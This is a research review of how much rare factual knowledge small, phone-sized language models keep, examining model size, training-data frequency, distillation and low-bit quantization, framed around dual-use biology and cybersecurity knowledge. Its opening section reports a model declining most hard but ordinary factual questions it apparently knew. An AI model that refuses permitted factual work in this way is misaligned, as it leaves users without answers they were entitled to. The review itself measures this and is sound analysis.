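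Refusals are a bigger concern, because refusing to answer lowers a model's score as much as lacking the fact does. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of tier 5 questions and scored 51% overall, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% and scored 73%. The older model's higher score suggests that Sonnet 4 contains many of the facts it refused to give.

Llama 3.2 3B also declined most tier 4 questions, so its 7% score could understate how many of these facts it retains. Gemma 3 4B almost never declined, but it also answered only 7% of tier 4 questions correctly and got 91% wrong. Declined questions can't explain that result, so phone-sized models probably do lack most of these facts.

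### Facts per parameter over time

If developers were learning to store facts more efficiently, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2026 would know more than one from 2023. Li tested this with 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, by adding release dates to the formula:

score = b₀ + b₁ · log₁₀ P + b₂ · (months since January 2024).

At a fixed model size, scores improved by an estimated 0.13 percentage points per month (the coefficient b₂), with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no improvement. By one estimate, the model size needed for a given level of reasoning ability halves every 3.5 months. If factual knowledge had kept pace with that, b₂ would have been about 1.29.

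The test doesn't rule out slow progress. At the top of the confidence interval, a year of progress would add about 4 points, as much as nearly doubling the model's size. When Li left out models with fewer than 1 billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.20 points a month and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06).

Refusals could also hide some progress. Llama 3.1 8B scored 39%, below the older Llama 3 8B's 44%, but in tier 4 it gave fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones, which suggests that it had become more likely to decline to answer. Even so, a gain as fast as the one in reasoning would be hard to miss. A phone-sized model released in 2026 probably retains about as many obscure facts as its predecessors, or slightly more.

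### Effective mention frequency

A fact about a famous subject can still be rare in training data. Thousands of documents mention a well-known bridge, but few give the year it opened. The quantity that matters is what Li calls "effective mention frequency", the number of training documents that attach the particular fact to the right name in a form the model can retrieve.

Nobody outside the developers can count these documents, so Li's evidence is indirect. Li compared public signs of how much people write about a subject with the number of models that answered a question about it.

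For the most prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding or opening year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Evidently, the names of famous places and institutions are repeated much more widely than their dates. Models recalled the founding years of academic journals more often than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns less often. Li suggests this is because bibliographies repeat details about journals, while a town's founding date usually appears only in the history section of an encyclopedia article.

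Li's results for 345 computer scientists also show that importance is a poor guide to which people models recognize. Citation counts and a related measure explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognized each person. Researchers behind a very widely used software tool, or with their own Wikipedia page, were recognized by at least 86% of models regardless of citations. Li attributes this to tutorials, course notes and software documentation that repeat their names. Recognition also varied by field, averaging 44% for researchers in programming languages, 28% for computer security and 18% for computer architecture. Some of these comparisons rest on small samples, and Li didn't measure the tutorials and course notes directly.

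### When sources disagree

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, looked for rare facts by starting with documents instead of subjects. They took web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training data and searched for pairs that contradicted each other. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. After checking that independent sources supported both versions, they had 1,094 questions.

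Recall of a fact is complete if the model gives both versions and nothing false. The six models below 10 billion parameters achieved complete recall on an average of 5.48% of questions, compared with 52.38% for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the best model above 1 trillion.

Those figures exaggerate the difference in ordinary knowledge, since most people would be satisfied with one well-supported answer. If every response that gave at least one version and nothing false is counted as correct, the small models average 38% and Kimi K3 reaches 98%.

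| Model | Both versions | At least one version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 1.4% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 18.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.7% | 35.6% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 5.2% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 97.6% |

The two Gemma 4 models matter most here because Android's Gemini Nano 4 is based on them. They did worse than Qwen3.5-4B, even though both have more total parameters.

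At 38%, the small models appear to do much better than they did in Li's upper tiers. The most likely reason is that these facts aren't very rare. The team kept a question only if reputable public sources, such as Wikipedia, supported both answers, which removed facts that appear on just one or two obscure pages. Kimi K3's near-perfect score also suggests that the facts were well documented.

The results support the idea that a model needs exposure to each specific statement to learn it. Pan and colleagues counted the pages in their collection that backed each version. Models tended to fail outright less often when more pages backed the common version, and to recall more completely when more pages backed the less common one. Repeated exposure to a subject didn't teach a model the less common version unless enough pages stated it. These are correlations with page counts from a stand-in for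 the developers' actual training data.

Step-by-step reasoning didn't make up for missing facts. When the team switched it on in the Qwen3.5 models, complete recall fell slightly at 2 billion and 4 billion parameters and rose by 0.7 to 4.4 points in the larger models. In Li's tests, reasoning added an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models but didn't help with the most obscure questions. Reasoning can help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but a small model has stored fewer of them.

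### What this predicts for dual-use knowledge

None of these studies tested models on hazardous facts, so applying their results to dual-use knowledge is an inference. The simplest prediction is that phone-sized models keep widely taught concepts and lose most of the details that appear in only a few papers. They should recall how a vaccine prepares the immune system and why encryption needs a key as well as they recall the facts in Li's first two tiers, where models of this size score around 80% to 100%. Their recall of the best growing temperature for one strain of yeast, or the default settings in one release of a mail server, should be closer to their recall of the facts in tiers 4 to 6, where scores are mostly in single figures. The content of advanced courses and standard manuals falls between these two groups, and a small model probably keeps only some of it.

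Some evidence suggests that specialist fields follow the general pattern. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 recent models on the 2026 editions of Japanese accounting, tax and banking exams. Most errors came from missing knowledge, and calculation errors were rare. None of the models was phone-sized, so these gaps appear even in models that can store far more facts.

The number of papers on a subject doesn't reliably predict which details a small model will keep. Going by effective mention frequency, a software flaw that made the news should be easy to retain, because articles, advisories and databases all repeat its name and the product it affected. An equally serious flaw described in only one bulletin should be much harder to retain. In biology, a technique taught in every laboratory course should be more likely to survive than one team's adjustments to it, however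 important those are.

There is also reason to expect small models to do better on technical details than on Li's questions, because Li deliberately chose facts that nobody can work out, whereas many technical details follow a general rule. A model that has never encountered a particular strain of baker's yeast can still suggest growing it at about 30°C, because that suits most strains. But it will get the exceptions wrong, and they make up much of specialist knowledge.

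Training choices could change which facts a particular model keeps. Developers can increase how often a model sees a fact in training by adding rewritten versions of scientific papers, or reduce it by filtering out hazardous documents. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are the same size, but their results on academic references differ sixfold.

Small models also differ in what they do when a detail is missing. Llama 3.2 3B usually declined to answer Li's harder questions. Gemma 3 4B instead gave wrong answers to about 90% of the questions in tiers 4 to 6, so someone who asked it for a rare technical detail would usually get a false one.

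## Whether distillation passes on rare facts

Developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the strongest small models, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). A large teacher stores many rare facts that a phone-sized student would lack if it were trained on text alone. The evidence so far is that distillation mostly doesn't pass these facts on. If it did, small models could hold more specialist knowledge than the frequency of facts in their training text would suggest. Distillation improves reasoning a great deal and can help with facts that the teacher recalls reliably, but it does little for facts that the teacher recalls with low confidence.

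### One rare fact in the loss

Developers often mix the teacher's probabilities with the ordinary next-token target. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the loss at each position as

The distillation loss for a target token y is (1 − α) · [−log p_S(y)] + α · τ² · Σ q_T(v) · log[q_T(v) / q_S(v)], where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

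Here y is the token that came next in the text, and p_S(y) is the probability the student gave it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities, q_S, are from the teacher's, q_T. It is zero when they match. The number α sets the weight on matching the teacher, from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for training only on the teacher's probabilities.

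The temperature τ flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. At τ = 1 they stay the same. At τ = 2, probabilities of 90% for Canberra, 6% for Sydney and 1% for Melbourne would become roughly 73%, 19% and 8%, ignoring all other tokens. The student therefore learns more from how the teacher ranks unlikely answers. The factor τ² stops this flattening from weakening the teacher's influence.

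Suppose an invented strain of baker's yeast grows best at 27°C, while most strains grow best at 30°C. When the student reaches "grows best at" in a training document that states this fact, it gives "27" a probability of 2% and "30" most of the rest.

In ordinary training the target is one-hot, meaning 100% for the token that came next and 0% for everything else. The pull on a token, or how strongly a training step raises its score, is the target probability minus the student's current probability. For "27" that is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, close to the maximum. With a teacher and τ = 1, the pull becomes

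(1 − α) + α · p_T − p_S,

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to "27". The next table works this out for a teacher that knows the strain and gives "27" a probability of 90%, and for an unsure teacher that gives it 5%. When text and teacher both count, α is 0.5.

| Source of the target | Pull when the student is at 2% | Pull when the student is at 40% | Probability at which the pull stops |
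|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 0.98 | 0.60 | 100% |
| Text and knowledgeable teacher | 0.93 | 0.55 | 95% |
| Text and unsure teacher | 0.51 | 0.13 | 53% |
| Unsure teacher alone | 0.03 | −0.35 | 5% |

At this temperature, even a knowledgeable teacher slightly weakens the pull towards an answer that the text already states, but it adds information about the other tokens, as in the Canberra example. He and colleagues used τ = 2, which gives the teacher's part of the loss more weight, so a very confident teacher can pull towards the right answer more strongly than the text alone would.

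At the start of training, an unsure teacher roughly halves how strongly each example pushes the student toward "27". The student can still end up with "27" as its top answer, since 53% is more than any other token could get. But a rare fact appears only a few times in the training data, and the student now learns about half as much from each appearance. If the developer trains on the unsure teacher's probabilities alone, the student never learns the fact, however many documents state it.

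The problem is worse when the student has little spare capacity and can store one fact only by losing another. With a one-hot target, learning the strain's temperature cuts the loss from 3.9 to almost zero each time the fact appears. When the student trains only on the unsure teacher's outputs, a vague preference for 30°C already matches the target well, so learning the exception would increase the loss. A full student should therefore lose such facts first. This prediction follows from the formula, but nobody seems to have tested it on individual facts.

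There is evidence that small students struggle in general to imitate strong teachers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence between teacher and student always grew as teachers improved. Past a certain point, a better teacher produced a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap.

### Logits, written text and inherited weights

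Matching logits gives the student the most information per token, but the teacher and student normally need the same vocabulary. The developer also usually has to run the teacher throughout training, because its probabilities take up too much space to store. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) calculate in *MiniPLM* that the probabilities for 50 billion tokens, with a vocabulary of 150,000, would fill 30 petabytes.

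An option that takes less computation is to have the teacher write text and train the student on it in the ordinary way. The text contains only the facts that the prompts bring out. If the prompt asks for a beginner's guide to yeast, the teacher will write plenty about 30°C and nothing about the exceptional strain. Even if the prompt names the strain, a teacher that gives "27" a probability of 5% will write it about once in 20 attempts. The student then trains on the other 19 answers as though they were certain. Having the teacher rephrase existing documents avoids this problem, because the facts come from the documents.

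The developer can also start the student from the teacher's weights instead of random ones. Pruning removes some of the teacher's layers or makes them narrower, and distillation then recovers much of the lost performance. A student made this way starts with some of the teacher's stored facts, so a rare fact could survive even if the distillation text never mentions it.

That advantage doesn't show in the scores of two distilled models. Meta pruned Llama 3.2 3B from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it using larger Llama models' predictions. It scored about 32% on Li's obscure questions, which is what Li's line predicts for a model of its size. Gemma 3 4B, which Google distilled, scored about 33%, against a predicted 34%. Two models are too few to settle the matter, and the line itself includes other distilled models.

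### Distilled students against undistilled twins

A fair test compares a distilled model with one of the same size trained without distillation. Researchers have run many such tests, but few measured recall of facts.

In *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget*, Bui, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) gave the distilled and undistilled students the same amount of training time. They used masked language models, an older type that fills in blanks in text instead of predicting the next token. The smaller students had 67 million parameters. Running the teacher took time, so the distilled student processed only 2.6 billion tokens, compared with 4.6 billion for the undistilled one.

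They scored nearly the same, 77.3 and 76.9, on GLUE, a set of tests of grammar, sentiment and sentence meaning. Students also trained to match the teacher's internal activity did slightly better, at 78.5 and 78.8. When text was scarce and the students had to be trained on it repeatedly, ordinary distillation led by 79.8 to 78.5. None of these tasks requires specialist facts. The lost tokens could matter more for rare facts than they did on GLUE, because some of the documents left out of training might contain those facts.

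Gu and colleagues also held computing power equal, but used next-token models. Their students had 200 million, 500 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and their teacher had 1.8 billion. To produce teacher-written text, they gave the teacher the first 768 tokens of each 1,024-token passage and let it write the rest. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of commonsense, reading and school science.

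| Training method | 200M student | 500M student | 1.2B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 39.9% | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Matching logits | 39.9% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| Teacher-written text | 39.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% |
| MiniPLM | 41.3% | 44.8% | 46.6% |

MiniPLM, the paper's own method, uses the teacher only to choose training documents. It scores each document x by log[p(x)/p_ref(x)], where p(x) is the probability the teacher assigns to the document and p_ref(x) is the probability a tiny reference model assigns to it, and keeps the highest-scoring documents. This should favour text full of material that large models have learned and small ones haven't, so it could expose students to rare facts more often. The nine tests can't show whether it did, because none measures free recall of facts.

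Busbridge and colleagues, at Apple and Oxford, ran a much larger study, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's loss from its size, the number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. A distilled student can't reach a lower loss than an ordinary model if both have enough data and computing power. Distillation takes less computing power to reach the same loss, provided that a teacher already exists or will have other uses, and that the student's training stays below a threshold that rises with its size.

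A teacher speeds up learning without making the student any bigger, which fits the storage limits measured on invented biographies. But the formula predicts average loss over all tokens. Only a tiny share of tokens state rare facts, so a student could do badly on those with almost no effect on the average.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters with each of 24 teachers. The teachers had 0.7 billion to 8 billion parameters and had trained on 10 billion to 300 billion tokens. The undistilled student trained on the same text in the same order and averaged 40.1% across 15 benchmarks.

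The best teacher was no larger than the student, but had trained on six times as much text. It raised accuracy by 4.3%, or a little under 2 percentage points. An 8-billion-parameter teacher with the same amount of training raised it by only 2.8%. Even a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed raised it by 1.5%. Such a teacher can hardly know many facts that the student couldn't learn for itself, so at least part of the benefit of distillation must come from something other than passing on facts. The benchmarks included medical and general knowledge, but not free recall.

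Huber and colleagues' distilled student also reached a lower training loss than its counterpart trained without distillation, but their main test was retrieval from long inputs, which doesn't depend on stored facts.

### Closed-book questions

He et al., at Meta and two American universities, tested distilled and undistilled students with about 1.5 billion parameters, and scored factual recall separately from reasoning. They used closed-book questions, which ask a model for facts without giving it documents. The three fact tests require free recall. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, Natural Questions comes from real web searches, and SimpleQA contains short, difficult questions with one correct answer.

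The experiments covered two stages of training. In one set, the students started with random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the other, they had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. This second stage, which developers call mid-training, continues next-token training on a smaller, better selection of text before the model learns to hold conversations. Both sets used the same mixture of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and example instructions.

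In students trained from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall. During mid-training, it greatly improved reasoning but raised recall less than ordinary training did. The next table gives the mid-training results with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and α = 0.5. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, and "selective" is a method He and colleagues designed to reduce this shortfall in recall.

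| Student | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA | MMLU | Average of six reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training | 52.5% | 21.0% | 8.0% | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary mid-training | 56.7% | 25.5% | 8.7% | 43.6% | 26.1% |
| Distilled | 53.9% | 24.7% | 8.4% | 49.5% | 36.1% |
| Selectively distilled | 54.9% | 24.6% | 8.4% | 51.6% | 44.7% |
| Ordinary, after conversation training | 53.3% | 21.6% | 7.5% | 32.3% | 38.5% |
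| Distilled, after conversation training | 51.9% | 22.2% | 8.1% | 42.2% | 45.7% |
| Selectively distilled, after conversation training | 53.6% | 22.7% | 8.2% | 48.1% | 50.6% |

Before mid-training, the student averaged 27.2% on the three fact tests. Ordinary training added 3.1 points and distillation added 1.8, so the distilled student still learned facts, but more slowly. The teacher had much more factual knowledge than either student, so gaps in the teacher's knowledge can't fully explain distillation's smaller gain.

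The distilled student did better on MMLU and worse on TriviaQA, so multiple-choice scores alone would suggest that distillation had made it more knowledgeable. MMLU rewards reasoning about the options as well as memory, and an early-stage model may also fail because it handles the format badly. The student's jump from 26.9%, barely above chance, suggests that trouble with the format was part of the problem.

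He and colleagues trace the slower learning of facts to the teacher's uncertainty, which they measure as entropy:

H = −Σ p_T(v) · log p_T(v), summed over every token v.

Entropy measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability across possible tokens. The teacher's entropy was much lower on mathematics and instructions than on web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. The same difference appeared in teachers from four other model families, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3.

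The researchers sorted the test facts into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the start of the answer. By the end of ordinary pretraining, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group, where the teacher was most certain, but only 5% in the highest-entropy group. Most of the facts left to learn in mid-training were therefore ones for which the teacher's predictions gave little help. For the highest-entropy group, distillation cut the pull towards the right answer to about half its ordinary strength, as in the yeast example. This is roughly what remains at α = 0.5 when the teacher's part of the loss adds nothing.

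Under the same sorting, distillation improved the recall of students trained from scratch in the two groups where the teacher was most confident, but the advantage disappeared as the teacher's uncertainty rose. A phone-sized model distilled from the start may therefore learn common facts sooner without learning any more of the rare ones.

Entropy is an imperfect stand-in for rarity, however. A teacher may spread its probability because an answer can begin in several ways, even if it has learned the fact well. He and colleagues didn't count how many training documents stated each fact, so the link to rare facts is an inference, though a reasonable one.

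The practical damage to recall was also small. Of the three gaps after mid-training, only the one on TriviaQA was statistically significant. After both students had learned to hold conversations, their average recall was almost identical, at 27.5% for the ordinary one and 27.4% for the distilled one, partly because the ordinary student forgot more in the process. All the students, distilled or not, scored below 10% on SimpleQA, the hardest of the three tests.

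Developers can also avoid most of the trade-off with the selective method, which distils only the 20% of tokens on which the teacher is most certain and uses ordinary training for the rest. After conversation training, it gave the best average recall, 28.2%, and by far the best reasoning. These results come from small students and teachers of at most 13 billion parameters. A second experiment, with a 360-million-parameter student from another model family, produced the same pattern with more noise.

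### Teachers with suppressed knowledge

Distillation seems to preserve the suppression of a teacher's knowledge more reliably than it passes on rare facts. In 2025, Lee and colleagues reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a fresh student taught by a model whose knowledge of a subject has been suppressed tends to pick up the teacher's other abilities but not that knowledge. This makes sense if a student can learn only from what the teacher's outputs reveal.

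The result applies to students that start with random weights. A student pruned from a teacher with suppressed knowledge might retain traces of that knowledge in its weights. If the developer also mixes in ordinary training on text containing the missing facts, the student can learn them whatever probabilities the teacher assigns. Distillation from such a teacher therefore protects much better when the training text leaves out the same material.

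### What to expect for biology and cybersecurity

Distillation became common over the same years in which, as Li found, factual scores at a given model size hardly rose. This gives some indirect support to the view that distillation adds few rare facts, because recent small models should have outscored older ones if their teachers had been passing on many obscure facts. But Li didn't separate distilled models from the rest, so a modest gain could have gone unnoticed.

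None of the comparisons between distilled and undistilled students tested hazardous facts directly. The closest evidence is how confidently teachers predict different types of text. In the study by He and colleagues, scientific papers were among the texts that teachers predicted less confidently, so distillation probably does little to preserve a laboratory detail that appears in only a few papers. It should do more for widely taught biology, which a large teacher can predict with confidence.

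In cybersecurity, distillation may improve a model's programming without teaching it much about particular products and their flaws. After mid-training, a student model that He and colleagues distilled from a 13-billion-parameter teacher solved 8.6% of a set of short Python problems, compared with 4.8% for the undistilled model. Both scores are low, but the gain came from the same kind of training that slowed the learning of facts.

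## What low-bit quantization does to stored facts

To fit a trained model in a phone's memory, developers usually store most of its weights in 4 bits or fewer. Rounding the weights to 8 bits removes almost no factual knowledge, and rounding to 4 bits usually removes a little. At around 2 bits, the loss ranges from slight to total, depending on the model and the method.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest method divides the weights into groups and gives each group a grid of evenly spaced values. The spacing s depends on the largest weight in the group and the number of bits b:

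s = max|w| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1).

The developer divides each weight by s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. When the model runs, it multiplies the stored number by s. The whole numbers go from −127 to 127 at 8 bits, from −7 to 7 at 4 bits, and from −1 to 1 at 2 bits. Each range leaves one possible value unused so that it can include zero and be symmetric. The next table shows what happens to a group of four invented weights.

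| Original weight | 8 bits (s = 0.0055) | 4 bits (s = 0.1) | 2 bits (s = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −0.32 | −0.320 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0 | 0 |

Any weight smaller than half the spacing becomes zero. That removes one of the four weights at 4 bits and three at 2 bits.

A single large weight makes this worse for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 2.1, the 4-bit spacing would triple to 0.3, and 0.12 would round to zero too. Smaller groups limit the damage but require more scaling factors. At 16 bits per factor, groups of 128 weights add 0.125 bits per weight, and groups of 32 add 0.5.

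### Rounding after training or during it

Better methods of rounding after training look at what the errors do to the model's calculations. GPTQ, one of the most widely used, chooses the rounded weights Ŵ of each layer to minimize

‖WX − ŴX‖²,

where W is the original weights and X is a sample of the layer's inputs, called calibration data. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts those it hasn't reached yet to cancel the errors made so far. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model.

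In quantization-aware training, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, and each training step adjusts the underlying unrounded weights. In the 2-bit column above, −0.32 rounds to zero because it falls just short of the −0.35 cutoff. If that zero makes the predictions worse, training can push the weight past the cutoff, so it rounds to −0.7, or change neighbouring weights to compensate. Training can make these corrections only for facts in the training text, so this method presumably protects common facts better than rare ones.

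### Recall at 8 and 4 bits

Allen-Zhu and Li used GPTQ to quantize models they had trained on invented biographies. With 8-bit weights, the models still held about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when they were at full capacity. With 4-bit weights, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter. For a model with 3 billion parameters, capacity would drop from about 6 billion bits of facts to 2.1 billion. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need quantization during training.

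Ordinary models lose much less at 4 bits. *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one Llama and two Qwen models on 9,696 questions about 26 kinds of fact, such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother. It compared GPTQ with two other methods of rounding after training, AWQ and BitsAndBytes. The table omits Llama's GPTQ version because the paper labels it 4-bit in one place and 8-bit in another.

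| Model | 16 bits | 8-bit BitsAndBytes | 4-bit BitsAndBytes | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | 72.2% | 71.8% | – |

Apart from one whose accuracy collapsed, the 4-bit models lost 3% to 8% of their correct answers. Wang and colleagues report that smaller models in the same family lost more, but the difference is slight. With AWQ, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 4.2% of its correct answers and the 14-billion-parameter one lost 3.4%.

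The losses were mostly in facts that the models had only partly learned. Qwen2.5-7B named every capital city correctly in every version, but it named people's mothers correctly 39% of the time at 16 bits and 32% to 34% of the time at 4 bits.

The 14-billion-parameter model's sharp drop in score under 4-bit GPTQ probably doesn't mean it lost the facts. On a second test, with questions like "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the quantized model scored 23.3%, against 24.7% for the original. A model that had lost two-thirds of its facts should have done much worse.

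Quantization occasionally improved recall. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on national currencies rose from 93% to 97% with AWQ. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rounding noise sometimes helps, but gains this small could also be chance. They conclude that no loss was severe enough to rule quantization out. That is reasonable for most of the versions they tested, but hard to reconcile with the one that collapsed. They didn't test 2-bit weights or quantization-aware training.

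Scores on multiple-choice tests fall even less. *UniComp* (2026) reports that quantized versions of two models kept more than 97% of their original scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, and *ACE-Compression* (2026) also found that scores on broad academic exams were relatively stable. Quantization can also weaken a model's refusals while leaving its knowledge in place.

### Below 4 bits

In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models in the quantized versions that people download. They asked each model to define 429 rare English words, such as "recondite", and use each in sentences. The smallest versions average about 2.6 bits per weight, because they store the most sensitive parts of the model more precisely than the rest.

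The standard 4-bit versions showed no significant loss in any model with at least 1 billion parameters. At 2.6 bits, the seven models below 2 billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of their correct definitions. Most larger models lost little, but of the ten between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters, the sizes that matter for phones, six lost between 2% and 14%, one lost 43%, and three stopped producing usable text.

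Small models often kept using words they could no longer define. At 16 bits, IBM's Granite 4.0 1B correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. At 2.6 bits, it answered that "dirge" wasn't a recognized English word, but it also wrote the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

The loss also depends on how the quantized file was made. Ollama and Unsloth both distribute quantized versions of Llama 3.2 1B. At the lowest setting, Ollama's version lost 61% of its definitions and Unsloth's lost 44%.

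Rounding a model's weights to a true 2 bits after training usually fails. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, found that 2-bit GPTQ left Qwen3 models near chance on multiple-choice tests, while 3-bit versions were usable. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. The model answered 26.0% correctly at 16 bits and at most 1.9% after 2-bit rounding with any of three common methods. With AQLM, a method designed for very low bit widths, it answered 12.3% correctly, less than half its 16-bit score.

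The experiments on rare words and PopQA all rounded finished models, so their results don't transfer directly to Apple's 2-bit model or the mobile versions of Gemma 4. The developers of those models used quantization-aware training, which accounts for rounding during training. This should work better than rounding a finished model, but the experiments didn't test how many rare facts it saves.

### Whether rare facts go first

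Smith and colleagues' account of interference predicts that low-bit quantization will damage rare facts more than common ones, because rounding adds noise to every calculation and a rare fact's signal is already closer to the noise.

The rare-word results fit that prediction. At 2.6 bits, Llama 3.2 3B lost 14% of its definitions of rare words and none of its definitions of common words. Among the rare words, models usually lost the largest share of definitions for the rarest ones. Liquid AI's LFM2-1.2B lost 51% of the definitions it had known in the rarest third of the list and 21% in the least rare third.

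But these words are far more common than most specialist facts. A typical one appears about 200 times per billion words of English, so a trillion-word training set would contain it about 200,000 times. A 3-billion-parameter model that can still define "recondite" at 2.6 bits could easily have lost a detail that appeared in five papers.

Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, tested recall of facts more directly in four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Their main experiments rounded the activations, the intermediate numbers that the weights multiply, to 4 bits. They measured how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer a question about it.

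With the best quantization settings, each model lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model gave. Three models lost only 6% to 9% of the correct answers that all the others also gave, and the smallest model lost 19%. Some answers that only one model gets right are lucky guesses, which any disturbance could change, but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for each model's confidence in the right answer. Random noise of a similar size removed the same kinds of fact, as the interference account would predict.

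Wu and colleagues found the opposite in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters. On PopQA, the models lost a larger share of their correct answers about popular subjects than about obscure ones. The difference was small at 4 bits, and the pattern was less consistent on a second set of questions.

One possible explanation is that PopQA ranks questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page, which is a poor guide to how often training documents state a given fact. The few questions about obscure subjects that a model gets right may also be easy to guess, and quantization harms guessing less than recall. Sathyanarayanan and Xu's result is more relevant to phone-sized models because they tested models of that size.

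Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often remained fairly confident in answers that had become wrong. Someone asking a heavily quantized model for a technical detail may therefore get no warning if the answer is wrong.

### The limit at 2 bits per weight

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 3 billion weights holds 6 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li's results predict that a model of that size stores the same amount of factual knowledge before quantization. To keep all of it, the 2-bit model would have to use every bit for facts, leaving none for grammar, arithmetic or programming, whatever training method was used.

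Models use only part of their storage for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's full models stored 2 bits of knowledge in each 8-bit weight, or 25% of the space, and 0.7 bits in each 4-bit weight, or 17.5%. If a 2-bit model with 3 billion parameters also used 25%, it would store 0.5 bits per parameter, or 1.5 billion bits in total. A specialist field of a million 50-bit facts would take up 3.3% of that capacity, compared with 0.8% before quantization. The field would still fit easily, but all the model's facts would have to fit in a quarter of the original capacity.

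This limit forces a model to lose facts only if it is nearly full. A model that training left half empty could, in principle, keep all its facts at 2 bits. The modest losses of ordinary models at 4 bits suggest that they have some unused capacity, or that they store common facts robustly enough to survive rounding.

Low-bit quantization also weakens skills. Zhou and colleagues fitted separate formulas for memorization, application of knowledge and reasoning across 293 quantized versions of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. Reasoning was the most sensitive to the number of bits, while memorization depended more on the amount of calibration data. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), performance fell up to four times as much on hard mathematics problems as on easier ones. Quantization therefore doesn't reliably remove facts while preserving reasoning.

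### A large quantized model or a smaller one

To fit a memory limit, a developer can quantize a large model heavily or store a smaller model at higher precision. The next table compares the two options, with the scores in each row taken from the same test. The memory figures count only the weights. The Qwen3-4B result also uses 4-bit activations.

| Test | Larger model | Score | Smaller model | Score |
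|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual recall (Wang and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-14B, 4 bits, about 7 GB | 70.3% | Qwen2.5-7B, 8 bits, about 8 GB | 63.0% |
| TriviaQA (Sathyanarayanan and Xu) | Qwen3-4B, 4 bits, 2 GB | 38.5% | Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits, 3.4 GB | 35.5% |
| Rare words (Singh and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B, 2.6 bits, 1 GB | 77% | Llama 3.2 1B, 16 bits, 2.4 GB | 82% |
| Rare words (Singh and colleagues) | Granite 4.0 3B, 2.6 bits, 1 GB | 82% | Granite 4.0 1B, 16 bits, 2 GB | 84% |

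At 4 bits, the larger model, Qwen3-4B, retains more facts than the smaller one while using less memory, but its lead on TriviaQA depends on a good rounding method. With a worse method, it scored 34.0%, slightly below the smaller model. In the experiments on invented biographies, models stored 2 bits of knowledge per parameter at 8-bit precision but only 0.7 at 4-bit. At those rates, a 4-bit model would store less than an 8-bit model with half as many parameters, which takes the same memory. However, those models had stored as much as they could hold, and the Qwen models probably hadn't.

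At 2.6 bits, the larger model loses its advantage. The 1-billion-parameter models in the table use more memory at 16 bits, but their standard 4-bit versions do about as well and take up less than 1 GB. For a developer who can only round weights after training, going far below 4 bits to fit a larger model seems a bad choice, at least for this kind of knowledge.

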